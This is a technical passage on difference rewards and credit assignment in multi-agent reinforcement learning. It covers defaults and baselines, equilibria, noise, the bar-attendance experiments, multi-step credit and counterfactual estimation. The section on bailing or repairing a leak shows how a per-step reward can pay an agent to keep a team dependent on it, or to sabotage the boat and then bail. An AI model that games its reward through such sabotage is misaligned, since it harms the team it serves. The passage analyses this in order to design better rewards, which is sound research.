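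In the two-agent example, where the team reward is 8 if both agents work, 9 if one works and 0 if neither does, the agents can settle with one working and the other idling under every default. In another equilibrium, each agent works 90% of the time, because working and idling then both give an average team reward of 8.1. A baseline lowers both averages equally, so it doesn't remove this equilibrium either.

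In *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017) let the designer pick any default and show that the resulting game is an exact potential game with the team reward as its potential. The team's best arrangement is therefore always an equilibrium, as with marginal contributions, but agents that improve their rewards one at a time may stop at a worse equilibrium.

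For some learning rules, the default makes no difference at any step. In log-linear learning, one agent at a time reconsiders its action and picks a′ with probability

exp(β·U(a′)) / Σ exp(β·U(a″)), summed over the agent's possible actions a″.

Here U is the agent's reward given its teammates' current actions, and β sets how strongly the agent favours higher rewards. Subtracting a baseline b multiplies every exponential by exp(−βb), and this factor cancels. Agents with a difference reward therefore choose actions with the same probabilities as agents with the team reward. However, the rule assumes that an agent knows the reward for each of its actions, which most learners have to estimate from noisy trials.

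Policy-gradient methods learn from such trials, and the default does not change their expected adjustment. Foerster and colleagues relied on this for COMA. The effect of any baseline that does not depend on the agent's own action cancels out on average, as long as the teammates choose independently of the agent. They do not choose independently if they see the agent's action first, as they often do in tasks with several steps.

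### Bad equilibria survive any default

If the default leaves all the equilibria in place, the bad ones remain too. An example from Konda and colleagues, with numbers filled in, shows how a team can get stuck in one. Three sites are worth 1, 1.1 and 0.1. Agent 1 can cover the first or second site, and agent 2 can cover the second or third. Covering a site twice adds nothing. Agent 1 chooses first and takes the second site. Agent 2 would add nothing there, so it takes the third, and the team earns 1.2. Neither agent can now improve the total by moving alone, but the team would earn 2.1 if agent 1 covered the first site and agent 2 the second.

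In *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019) measure this kind of loss by the price of anarchy, a ratio that compares the best arrangement with the worst equilibrium. They observe that the ratio stays the same if a designer adds a constant to each agent's reward or rescales all the rewards by the same factor. A difference reward subtracts an amount that varies with the teammates' actions, but this also preserves the equilibria, so the price of anarchy is the same as for the shared team reward.

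Konda and colleagues calculate the worst case for tasks in which each additional agent on a resource adds less than the one before. With the shared reward, and therefore with marginal contributions, the total at the worst equilibrium can be as low as 1/(1 + C) of the best possible total, but no lower. C is the fraction by which an added agent's contribution falls below the first agent's when a resource is very crowded. If extra agents eventually add nothing, as at the three sites, C is 1 and the guarantee is one half. The sites example approaches this limit as the third site's value and the second site's advantage over the first shrink towards zero. Letting the agents revise their choices for more rounds does not improve the guarantee.

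The designer can remove a bad equilibrium only by changing what agents prefer. Suppose an agent gets half a site's value for joining a teammate there. Agent 2 then goes to the second site for a reward of 0.55, agent 1 moves to the first site for a reward of 1, and the team earns 2.1. This reward is not order-preserving, because agent 2 gains from a move that at first adds nothing for the team. Rewards of this general kind can raise the guarantee to 1 − C/e, which is 63% when C is 1. But the design that achieves this may do arbitrarily badly if the agents have time for only one round of choices. The gain may also be small in ordinary cases. Konda and colleagues found that the designs differed much less on average than in the worst case, across 100 random problems with 20 agents defending targets.

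Agents can also escape by making occasional mistakes. If agent 1 tries the first site by mistake, the team loses only 0.1, and agent 2 can then gain 1 point by moving to the second site. Log-linear learning uses such mistakes, and Brown and colleagues explain that when β is large, it spends nearly all its time in the long run in the arrangements with the highest team reward. This works equally well with the shared reward and with any difference reward, so the escape is due to the learning rule rather than the default.

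### When the default does change behaviour

The cancellation requires a baseline that does not depend on the agent's own action. Shapley shares violate this condition, which is why a second worker may join in when it should stay out. A default action can violate it too. Suppose an agent sets a speed v and the team reward is 10v − v², which is highest at v = 5. If the designer sets the default to half the speed the agent chose, the difference reward is 5v − 0.75v². This is highest at a speed of about 3.3, where the team reward is 22.2 instead of 25. Any fixed default speed would avoid this problem.

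The default also matters if an agent can leave the team, because the agent compares its reward with what it could get elsewhere, and the baseline does not cancel from that comparison. When agent 1 works beside an idle teammate, it gets 9 if its default is "idle" but 0 if its default is "work". If it could get 3 elsewhere, it would stay under the "idle" default but leave under the "work" default, reducing the team reward from 9 to 0. Employees and firms can leave, but programs in training usually cannot.

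Comparing rewards between agents is unsafe for a similar reason. Suppose two workers each add 5 to a job, but the first has the default "idle" and the second has the default "work". They get rewards of 5 and 0 for identical contributions. Both still learn to work, but a designer who copied the workers with the highest rewards and discarded the rest would wrongly drop the second. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) defines order preservation by what happens to one agent's reward when that agent alone changes. The definition doesn't cover other agents' rewards or simultaneous changes by several agents, which is why collusion is possible.

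A less obvious exception arises when an agent loses track of what a teammate is doing, for example because a radio link fails. Brown and colleagues consider agents that replace the unknown reward with a summary of the possible ones, such as the highest, the lowest or the mean. In the example of the two agents, agent 1 would then compare these figures for working and idling:

| Agent 1's reward | Highest | Lowest | Mean |
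|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 9 and 9: either | 8 and 0: work | 8.5 and 4.5: work |
| Default "idle" | 9 and 0: work | −1 and 0: idle | 4 and 0: work |
| Default "work" | 0 and 1: idle | 0 and −9: work | 0 and −4: work |

The mean gives the same choice in every row because the baseline lowers both means equally. The highest and lowest figures can give different choices, because the figures for working and idling may come from different actions of the teammate and so be lowered by different amounts. If the default is "idle", an optimistic agent assumes that its teammate is idling, because its own work is then worth the most. If the default is "work", it assumes that it isn't needed.

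Brown and colleagues prove that the consequences can be severe in potential games, the broad class that includes difference rewards. In the games they construct, one agent loses track of a single teammate whose action barely affects that agent's reward, yet every outcome the team might then settle on is almost worthless. This happens whichever reasonable summary the agent uses. The shared reward is safer if the agent assumes the highest possible reward, because the team's best arrangement then remains an equilibrium and no new equilibria appear. The agent is assuming that its teammate will do what is best for the agent, which under a shared reward is also best for the teammate.

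That advantage is limited, because even with the shared reward, log-linear learning can end up in a nearly worthless arrangement after one such failure. But if none of the teammate's partners can see its action and they all assume the best, the result is close to optimal. These theorems concern specially constructed games and agents without memory, so they don't show how often a lost connection would do serious harm. The possible harm is also smaller when the team has few possible arrangements.

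### How much noise each default leaves

In the one-shot case, the default does not change an agent's goals, but it can greatly change how long the agent takes to learn which action serves them. Suppose both agents in the example work half the time. If agent 1 tries each action m times and records its rewards, the squared standard error of its comparison is (variance when working + variance when idling) / m. The sum of the two variances is therefore a good measure of how hard the comparison is.

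For agents that instead shift their policies after each trial, the variance that matters is that of the shift. As before, agent 1's preference for working changes by a multiple of its reward, which is now 0.5 after it works and −0.5 after it idles.

| Subtracted from the team reward | Sum of the two variances | Trials of each action for a standard error of 1 | Average shift towards working | Variance of the shift |
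|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.5 | 21 | 1 | 13.1 |
| The overall average, 6.5 | 20.5 | 21 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Reward with agent 1 idle | 25 | 25 | 1 | 4.1 |
| Reward with agent 1 working | 25 | 25 | 1 | 4.1 |
| Half-and-half average | 12.5 | 13 | 1 | 1.6 |

The average shift is the same in every row because the baselines cancel, but the noise differs a lot. For an agent that keeps records, either fixed default is worse than subtracting nothing. With "idle" as the default, the reward for working varies more with the teammate's behaviour than the team reward does.

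For an agent that shifts its policy after each trial, subtracting nothing is the worst choice, because a large positive reward pushes the policy towards whatever the agent just did. Subtracting the constant 6.5 solves most of this problem, requires no counterfactual, and leaves less noise than either fixed default. MAPPO's value network provides a baseline of roughly this kind, which helps explain why a shared reward can work well in small teams.

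Fixed defaults become worthwhile as the team grows. Suppose each extra teammate adds an independent amount with variance 1 to the team reward. This added variance affects only the first two rows, because the other baselines remove it. For an agent that keeps records, fixed defaults already beat the shared reward with three extra teammates. For an agent that shifts its policy, they beat the constant baseline only with seven or more.

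In the second column, the half-and-half average leaves exactly half as much noise as a fixed default, and this is true of any example with two actions. A fixed default leaves the full variance of the gap between the two actions, while the average leaves a quarter of it in the reward for each action, or half in total. With more actions, the noise depends on which action is the default. If a designer picks one of the agent's actions at random as the default, the expected noise is twice what an equal average of all the actions would leave, because the average squared difference between two randomly drawn numbers is twice their variance. Some fixed actions can leave less noise than that, but none leaves less than the average.

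### The bar experiments

The experiments with simulated bar visitors show both effects. In the 1999 version by Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, each of 168 players picks one of seven nights a week. A night with y visitors adds y·exp(−y/6) to the team reward, an amount that is highest with six visitors. The best plan is to put six players on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, which then adds almost nothing, for a total of about 13.2.

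Players with the shared reward and players with a difference reward whose default was "stay at home" both eventually reached the best result, and differed mainly in speed. In a variant where only one night counted, the shared reward took 1,250 weeks, about five times as long as the difference reward. When all seven nights counted, it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. In a typical outcome after 2,000 weeks, players with the difference reward had a total of 13.05 and those with the shared reward had 6.01.

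Wolpert and colleagues also tried a reward that does change the players' goals. It divides each night's enjoyment equally among those who came. These rewards add up to the team reward, so any change that benefits every player must benefit the team. But each player prefers an emptier night, regardless of how joining it affects the people already there. The players spread out until all seven nights were overcrowded, and the total was only 3.25 in the same comparison. Results under this reward got worse over time, whereas noise had only delayed the players who received the shared reward.

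Wolpert and Tumer then tested three defaults in the 2001 experiments described earlier: staying at home every night (all zeros), attending every night (all ones) and the average move. Players attended between one and six nights a week.

Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier account of the same comparison, used 60 players and averaged the results over 20 runs. The ideal attendance per night rose from 3 when players went out once a week to 15 when they went out six times, which kept crowding at a similar level. When each player goes out once a week, the best possible total is about 6.6, and spreading the players evenly across the nights gives 3.4. The table summarizes the results.

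| Subtracted | One night a week | Six nights a week | Effect of the amount of exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with the average move | Best | Joint best | Small, until moves were almost random |
| Reward with all zeros | Good | Slightly worse than with one night | Worked over a narrower range |
| Reward with all ones | Poor | Joint best | Lower results and a narrow range |
| Nothing (shared reward) | Poor | Much worse than with one night | Lower results and a narrow range |

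A setting called temperature controls how much the players explore. A player picks a move with probability proportional to exp(estimated reward / temperature), so a higher temperature makes its choices more random. The difference rewards worked best at temperatures between 0.01 and 0.02, and the shared reward worked best between 0.1 and 0.2. The experimenters compared each reward within its best range, so the shared reward did not do badly just because the temperature was tuned for the difference rewards.

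The temperature stayed constant in these runs, whereas in 1999 it fell over time. Players therefore never stopped experimenting, and noisy estimates could keep them permanently below the best result. This may be why the all-zeros default reached only a fairly good level with one night a week, even though it has the same equilibria as the average move.

Wolpert and Tumer also report that the effect of group size depends significantly on the choice of default. They conclude that reducing noise is worthwhile even when all the rewards being compared are order-preserving.

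Closeness to the average move explains the results of the all-ones default, but it explains those of the all-zeros default less well. The all-zeros default differs from the average by only 1/7 on each night when players go out once a week, but by 6/7 when they go out six times. If only this distance mattered, the all-zeros default should have done about as badly with six nights as the all-ones default did with one, but its performance fell only slightly. The two cases are not perfect mirror images, because the ideal attendance was different, but distance from the average move still seems to be only part of the explanation.

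*Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, by Wolpert and Lawson, suggests that low noise can matter more than order preservation. In simulated systems of 50 agents, order-preserving rewards consistently did worse than rewards that had less noise but sometimes ranked an agent's actions wrongly. An agent with few trials will often rank its actions wrongly anyway because of noise, so it may make fewer mistakes overall with a reward that is wrong in a few situations but much clearer in the rest. Order preservation is therefore most valuable when agents have enough trials to learn which actions earn more reward.

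### Noise from teammates' exploration

Whichever default the designer chooses, agents still learn to respond to their teammates' exploration. Suppose agent 1's teammate has decided to work, but idles in 20% of trials to explore. Working then gains agent 1 an average of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 9 = 1 point over idling under any default, so agent 1 learns to work. If its teammate learns the same lesson, both will be working when exploration ends, and the team will earn 8 instead of 9. In this example, any exploration rate above 10% changes which action is better on average, in addition to adding variance.

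HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues (2014) propose in *CLEAN Rewards to Improve Coordination by Removing Exploratory Action Noise* that agents explore privately. Each agent takes the action it currently thinks best and estimates the reward it would have received for an alternative. Its teammates never see the alternative, so they can learn from what the agent actually intends to do.

In the example, both agents would now work in every trial. Agent 1 would calculate that the team would have earned 9 instead of 8 if it had idled. This comparison uses the real joint action as the baseline, so the designer doesn't have to choose a default. However, agent 2 would calculate the same gain from its own idling. If both switched at once, the team would earn nothing, and each would then calculate a nine-point gain from working again. The agents need to switch at different times, or adjust slowly enough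 that one of them switches first.

HolmesParker and colleagues report that agents with CLEAN rewards outperformed both agents with the shared reward and agents with difference rewards in two test domains. *CLEAN Rewards for Improving Multiagent Coordination in the Presence of Exploration*, an earlier paper by HolmesParker, Agogino and Tumer, demonstrated the method with up to 1,000 agents in a congestion problem.

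Private exploration needs accurate counterfactuals more than an ordinary difference reward does. A difference reward uses the team's actual score for the action the agent took, and errors in the baseline cancel on average if they don't depend on that action. With private exploration, the estimated score is the agent's only evidence about the action it didn't take. If the program overestimates what the team would earn when agent 1 idles, agent 1 will learn to idle even when it should work.

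## When an agent's earlier actions change its later baseline

In a one-shot task, the agent's action cannot affect the baseline, so the baseline cancels when two actions are compared. In tasks with several steps, programs often compute a difference reward at each step and train the agent to maximize the sum. The agent's action at a given step still doesn't affect the baseline for that step, but its earlier actions do, because they helped create the situation in which the baseline is computed. An agent can therefore raise its total by bringing about situations in which its default action would do badly.

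This problem arises when a designer scores each step separately. The original definition did not have it. In their 1999 report, Wolpert and Tumer defined the team reward over whole histories of the system, so the baseline was the team reward for a whole altered history.

### Bailing or repairing a leak

Suppose a boat has a leak and one agent has two rounds to deal with it. The leak does 10 units of damage a round if the agent does nothing. Bailing reduces the damage to 2 units for that round. If the agent permanently repairs the leak in round one, the damage is 3 units in that round and none in round two, whatever the agent does then. The team reward is minus the total damage, and the default action is "idle".

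| | Bail twice | Repair in round one |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward, round one | −2 | −3 |
| Team reward, round two | −2 | 0 |
| **Total team reward** | **−4** | **−3** |
| Baseline, round one | −10 | −10 |
| Baseline, round two | −10 | 0 |
| **Total difference reward** | **16** | **7** |

The repair makes the team 1 unit better off, but it also raises the agent's second baseline by 10, so the agent ends up 9 units worse off. Once the boat is repaired, idling would do no harm and the agent can't earn any credit, so it gains by leaving the boat unrepaired. Over ten rounds, the team would lose 20 units if the agent kept bailing and only 3 if it made the repair, but the agent would collect 80 units for bailing and only 7 for the repair.

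A different default action doesn't help. For any fixed default, the agent's gain from bailing twice instead of repairing is the damage the default would leave in a leaking second round, minus 1. Even the best action leaves 2 units of damage in that round, so the gain is at least 1, and bailing twice wrongly ranks above repairing under every default. The gain is 9 with "idle" as the default, 2 with "repair" and 1 with "bail".

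"Idle" is the most dangerous of the three defaults because it can reward sabotage. Suppose the boat is sound, but the agent can drill a hole in round one, doing 1 unit of damage, and then bail in round two. If it does both, the team loses 3 units, but the agent earns −1 + 8 = 7, compared with 0 for leaving the boat alone. With "bail" as the default, drilling would earn −1, so the agent would not do it.

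### The own-average default makes the agent shortsighted

The own-average default fails on the leak too, but for another reason. In round two, the baseline is the average reward of the agent's policy in whatever situation the agent has reached, so the difference reward for that round has an expected value of zero:

E[r₂ − r̄₂ | situation in round two] = 0.

Here r₂ is the team reward in round two and r̄₂ is its average over the agent's policy. The equation holds whether the boat is sound or leaking, so on average round two adds nothing to the credit for the agent's choice in round one. That leaves only the immediate effects, −2 for bailing and −3 for repairing, so bailing gets 1 more credit than repairing.

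The same argument applies to every later step of a longer task, as long as the agents choose independently of each other in each situation. On average, this reward trains a policy-gradient learner as if the future did not matter. This result is derived from the definitions, not taken from published experiments.

An agent trained this way has no incentive to make itself needed. It wouldn't drill the hole, because that does 1 unit of damage immediately. But it would accept any later harm in exchange for an immediate benefit, however small.

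### A convergence theorem that fails on the leak

This conclusion contradicts a theorem in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, by Castellini, Devlin and colleagues. Their algorithm, Dr.Reinforce, computes a difference reward with an own-average default at every step. For each action, it adds up these rewards from that step to the end of the episode, then shifts the policy towards the action in proportion to the total. According to the theorem, under standard technical conditions the team's policies converge to a local optimum of the team reward.

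To test this on the leak, suppose the agent repairs with probability p in round one and otherwise bails. If the boat is still leaking in round two, the agent always bails. The expected team reward is −3p − 4(1 − p) = p − 4, so increasing p helps the team. The table compares the expected shift in the agent's preference for repairing.

| Learning signal | Credit for repairing minus credit for bailing | Expected shift towards repairing |
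|---|---|---|
| Team reward | +1 | +p(1 − p) |
| Dr.Reinforce with exact rewards | −1 | −p(1 − p) |

Dr.Reinforce's policy gradient is the same size as the team reward's but points in the opposite direction, so the agent learns to always bail. This isn't a local optimum, because even a small chance of repairing would raise the expected team reward. If the agent were unreliable and bailed only half the time in round two, repairing in round one would be worth 5 units more to the team than bailing, but the return Dr.Reinforce uses would still be 1 unit higher for bailing.

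The error is in the lemma behind the theorem. Castellini and colleagues group all the subtracted averages, from the current step to the last, into a single baseline. They then treat this baseline as fixed while summing over the agent's possible current actions, so that it cancels. This is correct for the current step's average, but the later averages depend on situations that the current action affects, so they cannot be moved outside the sum. A corollary that extends the lemma to learned reward models has the same error.

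The theorem holds if the agent's actions don't affect its later baselines. The algorithm can also work well where the theorem fails, as it did in the paper's tests. In one test, agents spread out over landmarks, and the reward depends on their distances from the landmarks. A move in the right direction usually raises the reward immediately, so even a shortsighted agent can learn to make it.

Li, Xie and Lu had already warned in *Difference Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2022) that difference rewards applied at each step can change what agents learn to do. They say the sum used in Dr.Reinforce has this problem.

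### Starting the default at the beginning of the episode

The simplest correction is to compare the real episode with one in which the agent idles from the start. In the leak example, the team would have earned −20 in that idle episode. The agent's actions can't change this figure, so the agent gets 17 for repairing and 16 for bailing twice, which restores the repair's one-unit advantage.

The drawback is having to work out how the whole episode would have gone. On a real boat, the other agents would have noticed the rising water and perhaps bailed, so the calculation needs a model of their reactions. The imagined episode also drifts further from the real one with each step, so the teammates' random choices have different effects in the two episodes, and subtracting one episode's total reward from the other's removes less noise.

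A program can shorten the comparison by restarting it at each decision. It compares a round-two action with idling from round two onwards, and doesn't add the result to the credit for round one. Agogino and Tumer's *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems* defines a difference reward of this kind, which adds up an action's effects from the moment the agent takes it until the episode ends.

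They develop it for a single agent that walks through a grid collecting rewards. Each square acts as a separate team member that chooses which way the walker leaves it. The null action ends the walk, so all later rewards are zero. The difference reward for a square is therefore everything the walker collects from that square onwards, which is also what a standard reinforcement learning method would credit to the move. With several walkers, the others would keep collecting rewards after one stopped, so the later baselines would not be zero. The paper leaves that case to future work.

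Agogino and Tumer also analyse a truncated version for programs that cannot yet see future actions. In the grid, this version reduces to the immediate reward. They compare this to discounting the future infinitely and call it unacceptable in most domains. They had considered the reward promising because it contains so little noise, but they warn that its flaw is not obvious from its definition. The own-average default, applied at each step, has the same flaw on average.

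In *QUICR-Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Agogino and Tumer later tested a method for dividing credit across both agents and time steps. On a traffic congestion problem, it did significantly better than the same kind of learner with single-step counterfactual rewards. That supports taking later effects into account, although a better total score doesn't show which mistakes the single-step learners were making.

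### Clamping everything the agent affects

Wolpert and Tumer proposed a correction that doesn't require simulating the alternative episode. They define an agent's effect set at a given time as everything in the later record, including other agents' behaviour, that would change if the agent's state at that time changed. The designer replaces everything in the set with fixed values, then subtracts the score of this altered record from the score of the actual one. Wolpert and Tumer prove that this reward is order-preserving however the system evolves, because nothing left in the altered record depends on the agent's action.

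In the leak example, the effect set of the round-one action includes the condition of the boat in round two. Suppose the record marks a leaking boat as 1 and a sound boat as 0, and the designer sets the agent's actions and everything in the effect set to zero. The altered record then has an idle agent, 10 units of damage in round one, and a boat that is sound in round two although nobody repaired it. This sequence of events is impossible, but the baseline is −10 whatever the agent does. Repairing earns 7 and bailing twice earns 6.

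If the designer clamps only the agent's actions and leaves the boat's real condition in the record, the totals are again 7 and 16. Scoring each step separately with a fixed default is therefore the same as clamping too little.

The designer also has to clamp the same things for every action. Suppose the designer clamps the boat's condition only after a repair, because bailing doesn't change the hole. The result is again 16 for bailing and 7 for repairing.

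Clamping too much is safer than clamping too little, because it only adds noise. But in a closely connected team, an agent's early actions may influence almost everything that happens later. Clamping all of it leaves a nearly constant baseline, so the agent in effect gets the noisy shared team reward. Clamping less reduces the noise but may make the reward misleading.

Wolpert and Tumer faced this choice in their routing simulations. The cost of crossing a router depended on its average load over a window of recent steps, so sending a packet now raised the cost for later packets. They left these later effects out of the reward because waiting for them would have delayed each router's feedback. They also ignored how one router's decision changes what other routers observe and learn. They acknowledge that the resulting reward was not exactly order-preserving. Their reported cost reductions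 over selfish routing came from this approximate version.

Ignoring later costs can raise a router's average cost even when it has no competitors. The paper describes a router that sends one packet per step down link A or link B, where each link's cost rises with the router's recent use of it. For example, let x be the share of recent packets sent down A, with a cost per packet of 3x on A and 3 − x on B. A router that always picks the link with the lower current cost settles where the two costs are equal, at x = 0.75, and its cost per packet is 2.25. An even split costs 1.5 on A and 2.5 on B, for an average of 2.

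### Subtracting an average of long-run values

COMA avoids the problem because its critic estimates the return over the rest of the episode. Suppose the agent repairs half the time and bails half the time in round one, then bails in round two if the boat is still leaking. The long-run values are −3 for repairing and −4 for bailing in round one, with an average of −3.5. Repairing gets an advantage of +0.5 and bailing gets −0.5, so the policy moves towards repairing.

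The difference comes from the order of adding and subtracting. COMA, the method of Foerster and colleagues, adds up the future rewards and then subtracts one average, which depends only on the current situation and the teammates' current actions. Dr.Reinforce subtracts an average at every step and then adds up the results. In the leak example the two signals point in opposite directions, although Li and colleagues write that they correspond to each other. However, COMA needs an accurate critic.

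### The dynamic pivot mechanism

In 2010, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki described a correction, the "dynamic pivot mechanism", that keeps a separate payment for each round. It extends the Clarke pivot payment to settings where people learn new private information over time. In each round, a participant receives their marginal contribution for that round, including the effect of the current decision on what everyone else could achieve later without them.

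Applied to an agent in a team, without discounting, the reward for round t is

r_t + V₀(s_{t+1}) − V₀(s_t).

Here r_t is the team reward for the round, and V₀(s) is what the team would earn from situation s onwards if the agent were absent. In the leak example, V₀ is −20 at the start. At the start of round two, V₀ is −10 if the boat is leaking and 0 if it is not.

| | Round one | Round two | Total |
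|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | −3 + 0 + 20 = 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Bail twice | −2 − 10 + 20 = 8 | −2 + 10 = 8 | 16 |

The agent gets the repair's full value immediately, so it has no reason to keep the team dependent on it. When the rounds are added up, every V₀ except the first cancels, leaving the team reward minus what the team would have earned without the agent. The agent also no longer gains from sabotage. If it drills a hole in a sound boat, it gets −11 in round one and recovers only 8 by bailing afterwards, so its total of −3 equals the team's loss.

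The mechanism also suits agents that can leave. If an agent acts well from any point onwards, its remaining rewards add up to what it still contributes, which cannot be negative if the agent can choose to do nothing. A constant baseline such as −20 gives the same incentives within the task, but does not by itself determine how to divide the agent's reward between rounds.

In Bergemann and Välimäki's model, a planner makes the decisions and the participants report what they know, so applying the formula to agents that choose their own actions adapts it to a different setting. The formula also requires an estimate of V₀, the team's prospects without the agent, which may be as hard to obtain as the imagined episode in the first correction.

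### Subtracting less from later steps

Li and colleagues use a similar cancellation with the own-average default. At each step, their reward subtracts the average for the current situation and adds the discounted average for the next one. Over an episode, all the averages cancel except the one for the current step, and Li and colleagues prove that this leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. In the leak example, the repair keeps its advantage of 1. However, the subtraction removes teammate noise only from the current step.

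Applying the same transformation repeatedly subtracts averages from more and more future steps, and in the limit gives the sum used in Dr.Reinforce. As a compromise, Li and colleagues therefore propose weighting the average for a reward l steps ahead by β^(l+1), where β is between 0 and 1. Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary team reward, and setting it to 1 gives the full difference reward at every step.

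In the leak example, if the agent reliably bails in round two, repairing has an advantage of 1 − 2β² over bailing, so the agent learns to repair only if β is below about 0.71. Over ten rounds the benefit of repairing lasts longer, and even with β = 0.95 repairing has an advantage of about 3.7, although its true advantage is 17. With β = 1, bailing has an advantage of 1 however long the task lasts. A small reduction in β can therefore prevent the worst mistakes in long tasks.

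The experiments fit this pattern. Higher values of β worked better in a game with 16 agents and 16 steps, where only one agent's action counted at each step and no action affected later rewards. The researchers then used three tasks in which teams of three to five agents moved into position around landmarks or in a formation. Agents generally learned faster with β = 1 or β = 0.95 than with β = 0, but β = 1 usually ended with a lower score than β = 0.95, and sometimes with a lower score than β = 0. Because the rewards in these tasks were easy to predict, Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to the change in what the agents were learning to do, not to prediction errors. They did not measure the two causes separately in these tasks.

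### Do trained agents make themselves needed?

A fixed default such as "idle" gives an agent an incentive to keep the team dependent on it. Li and colleagues' experiments used an own-average default, which gives no such incentive, and did not include a fixed one, so their results concern only shortsightedness.

Moghaddasi's wildfire simulation comes closer. The learning algorithm adds up one-step difference rewards over the episode, and the crews face a choice similar to bailing or repairing. They can wet a cell, which protects it for one step, or dig a fireline, which removes its fuel for good. The reward credits a fireline only for the burning it prevents in the step when the crew digs it, not for the spread it blocks later.

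On one fire that Moghaddasi chose in advance, ground crews trained with this reward favoured wetting. We would expect this from the leak example, but wetting may also have been good tactics. It puts out a burning cell and uses no water in the main version of the simulation, while a fireline has to start from the edge of the map or from another fireline. The crews also didn't keep the fire going to earn more credit. The fire burned out after 69 steps, whereas under the shared reward it was still spreading at step 100. Across all the test fires, the difference reward gave better results than the shared reward.

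Moghaddasi did not test whether the crews were making themselves needed. The simulator can replay an episode to its end, so a direct test could train some crews on one-step credit and others on whole-episode credit, then compare how often each group digs firelines where a lasting barrier would save more of the map.

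## Can the counterfactual be measured accurately?

Every difference reward depends on the score the team would have earned if one agent had acted differently, which nobody observed. A designer can calculate that score from a formula, predict it with a learned model, or replay the moment with the agent's action changed. Formulas and replays can be exact, but many tasks allow neither, so methods based on deep networks usually learn to predict the score from experience. A learned model can look accurate but still lead to badly wrong credit for individual agents.

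### Formula, model or replay

Using a formula takes the least computation. In the bar game, the designer knows how total enjoyment depends on attendance, so recalculating it with one player moved to another night takes a line of arithmetic. But the formula has to cover everything that happens between the action and the score. The air traffic study had a formula for turning aircraft counts into penalties, but still needed a simulator to predict how the counts would change if an agent acted differently. Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016), in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, add that agents that compute their own rewards rarely know the formula or what all their teammates did.

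Replay needs no formula, because the program saves the simulation's state, restores it, changes one agent's action and runs the simulation again. This requires an extra run for each agent and a simulator that can return to any earlier moment with everything that affects what happens next, including the state of its random number generator. Replay doesn't work for a real fire, which can't be returned to an earlier state. Teams of language models are easier to restore, because the text written so far determines their state.

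A model that predicts the team's reward can be learned from experience alone. COMA's critic predicts the reward over the rest of the episode, which depends on how all the agents act later. Other models predict the reward for a single step, and the simplest predict it from one agent's action, ignoring its teammates' actions.

### Estimates from an agent's own records

Colby, Curran and Tumer (2015) tested the simplest kind of estimate in *Approximating Difference Evaluations with Local Information*. Each agent keeps a running average of the team reward that followed each of its actions. Its estimated difference reward is the actual team reward minus the stored average for its default action, so the agent needs to know only its own actions and the team reward. In a bar game with 1,000 players and ten nights, players using this estimate learned more slowly than players with exact difference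 rewards but ended up with nearly the same total, almost ten times that of players using the shared reward.

This result is better than we would expect. Much like the constant baseline discussed earlier, the stored average is the same whatever the teammates do on a given night, so subtracting it removes none of that night's teammate noise. The result may be better because the players kept records over 500,000 steps while the team's total was changing. A record from a bad period makes a night look worse than it is, and subtracting an average from about the same time corrects for this. The paper does not test this explanation.

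Colby, Kharaghani and colleagues (2015), in *Counterfactual Exploration for Improving Multiagent Learning*, used similar records to estimate CLEAN rewards, which let agents explore privately but normally require the formula for the team reward. With 1,000 imperfect measuring devices, the estimates achieved 98% of the exact CLEAN rewards' improvement over difference rewards. In a congestion task where the contributions of 1,000 agents had to add up to a target, the estimates reached 94% of the exact method's score when each agent had 15 actions. With ten actions, they reached only 75% and did worse than ordinary difference rewards.

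In some tests, teams that learned from estimated rewards scored higher than teams that learned from exact ones. Colby and colleagues suggest this is because exact rewards can lead many agents to switch at once, as with the two workers in the earlier example. Agents with estimates have different errors, so fewer of them switch at the same moment. Because inaccurate credit can raise a team's final score, that score is a poor test of whether the credit is accurate.

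### Predicting a reward instead of a return

The 2022 journal version of *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* examined whether a single step's reward is easier to learn than the return, the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode. Dr.ReinforceR, the learned version of the paper's algorithm, trains a network to predict the team reward for one step from the situation and everyone's actions. Each recorded step provides a correct training target. COMA's critic is harder to train because its targets include its own later predictions, and the correct values change whenever the agents' policies change.

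Dr.ReinforceR uses the actual reward for the action the agent took and uses its reward network only for the baseline, where errors do less harm. COMA uses its critic to estimate both the value of the action taken and the baseline.

The experiments used teams of three, five and eight agents on a 10-by-10 grid, with 30 runs for each method. In the first task, rovers spread out over landmarks and had to avoid collisions. Both the exact version of the algorithm and Dr.ReinforceR beat all the other learning methods at every team size, although their lead shrank as the team grew. In the second task, predators earned a reward while a randomly moving prey was within one cell of any of them. Dr.ReinforceR again came close to the exact version. Independent learners with the shared reward did almost as well, as did agents with local estimates of the kind Colby and colleagues proposed. Assigning credit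 to individual agents matters less in this task because each predator can help by reaching the prey.

COMA did very badly in the predator task, worse than a central critic with no counterfactual baseline. Its results in the rover task are less clear. In an earlier version of *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, which used ten runs and different settings, COMA learned good policies with three rovers, so its weaker rover results in the later version may be partly due to tuning.

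Castellini and colleagues also compared the networks' predictions with true values, estimating the true returns for COMA from 100 continuations of each situation. COMA's critic generally made larger errors relative to the range of true values, and with the rovers some errors exceeded the whole range. With larger teams of predators, however, its error on randomly chosen situations was very small. These predators had learned so little that most continuations earned nothing, and a critic that predicts nearly zero everywhere is then accurate but useless for choosing a predator's actions.

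Another test added random errors to the reward values in the baseline. Errors from a normal or uniform distribution largely averaged out, because the baseline is an average over five actions. Replacing some values with zero distorted the difference rewards more, especially for the rovers, whose rewards are rarely zero. Castellini and colleagues conclude that difference rewards resist common kinds of noise. But they measured how far the rewards moved, and rewards can move without changing the order of the actions, as when the baseline is too low by the same amount for every action. They also kept the first term exact, so the result does not apply to COMA.

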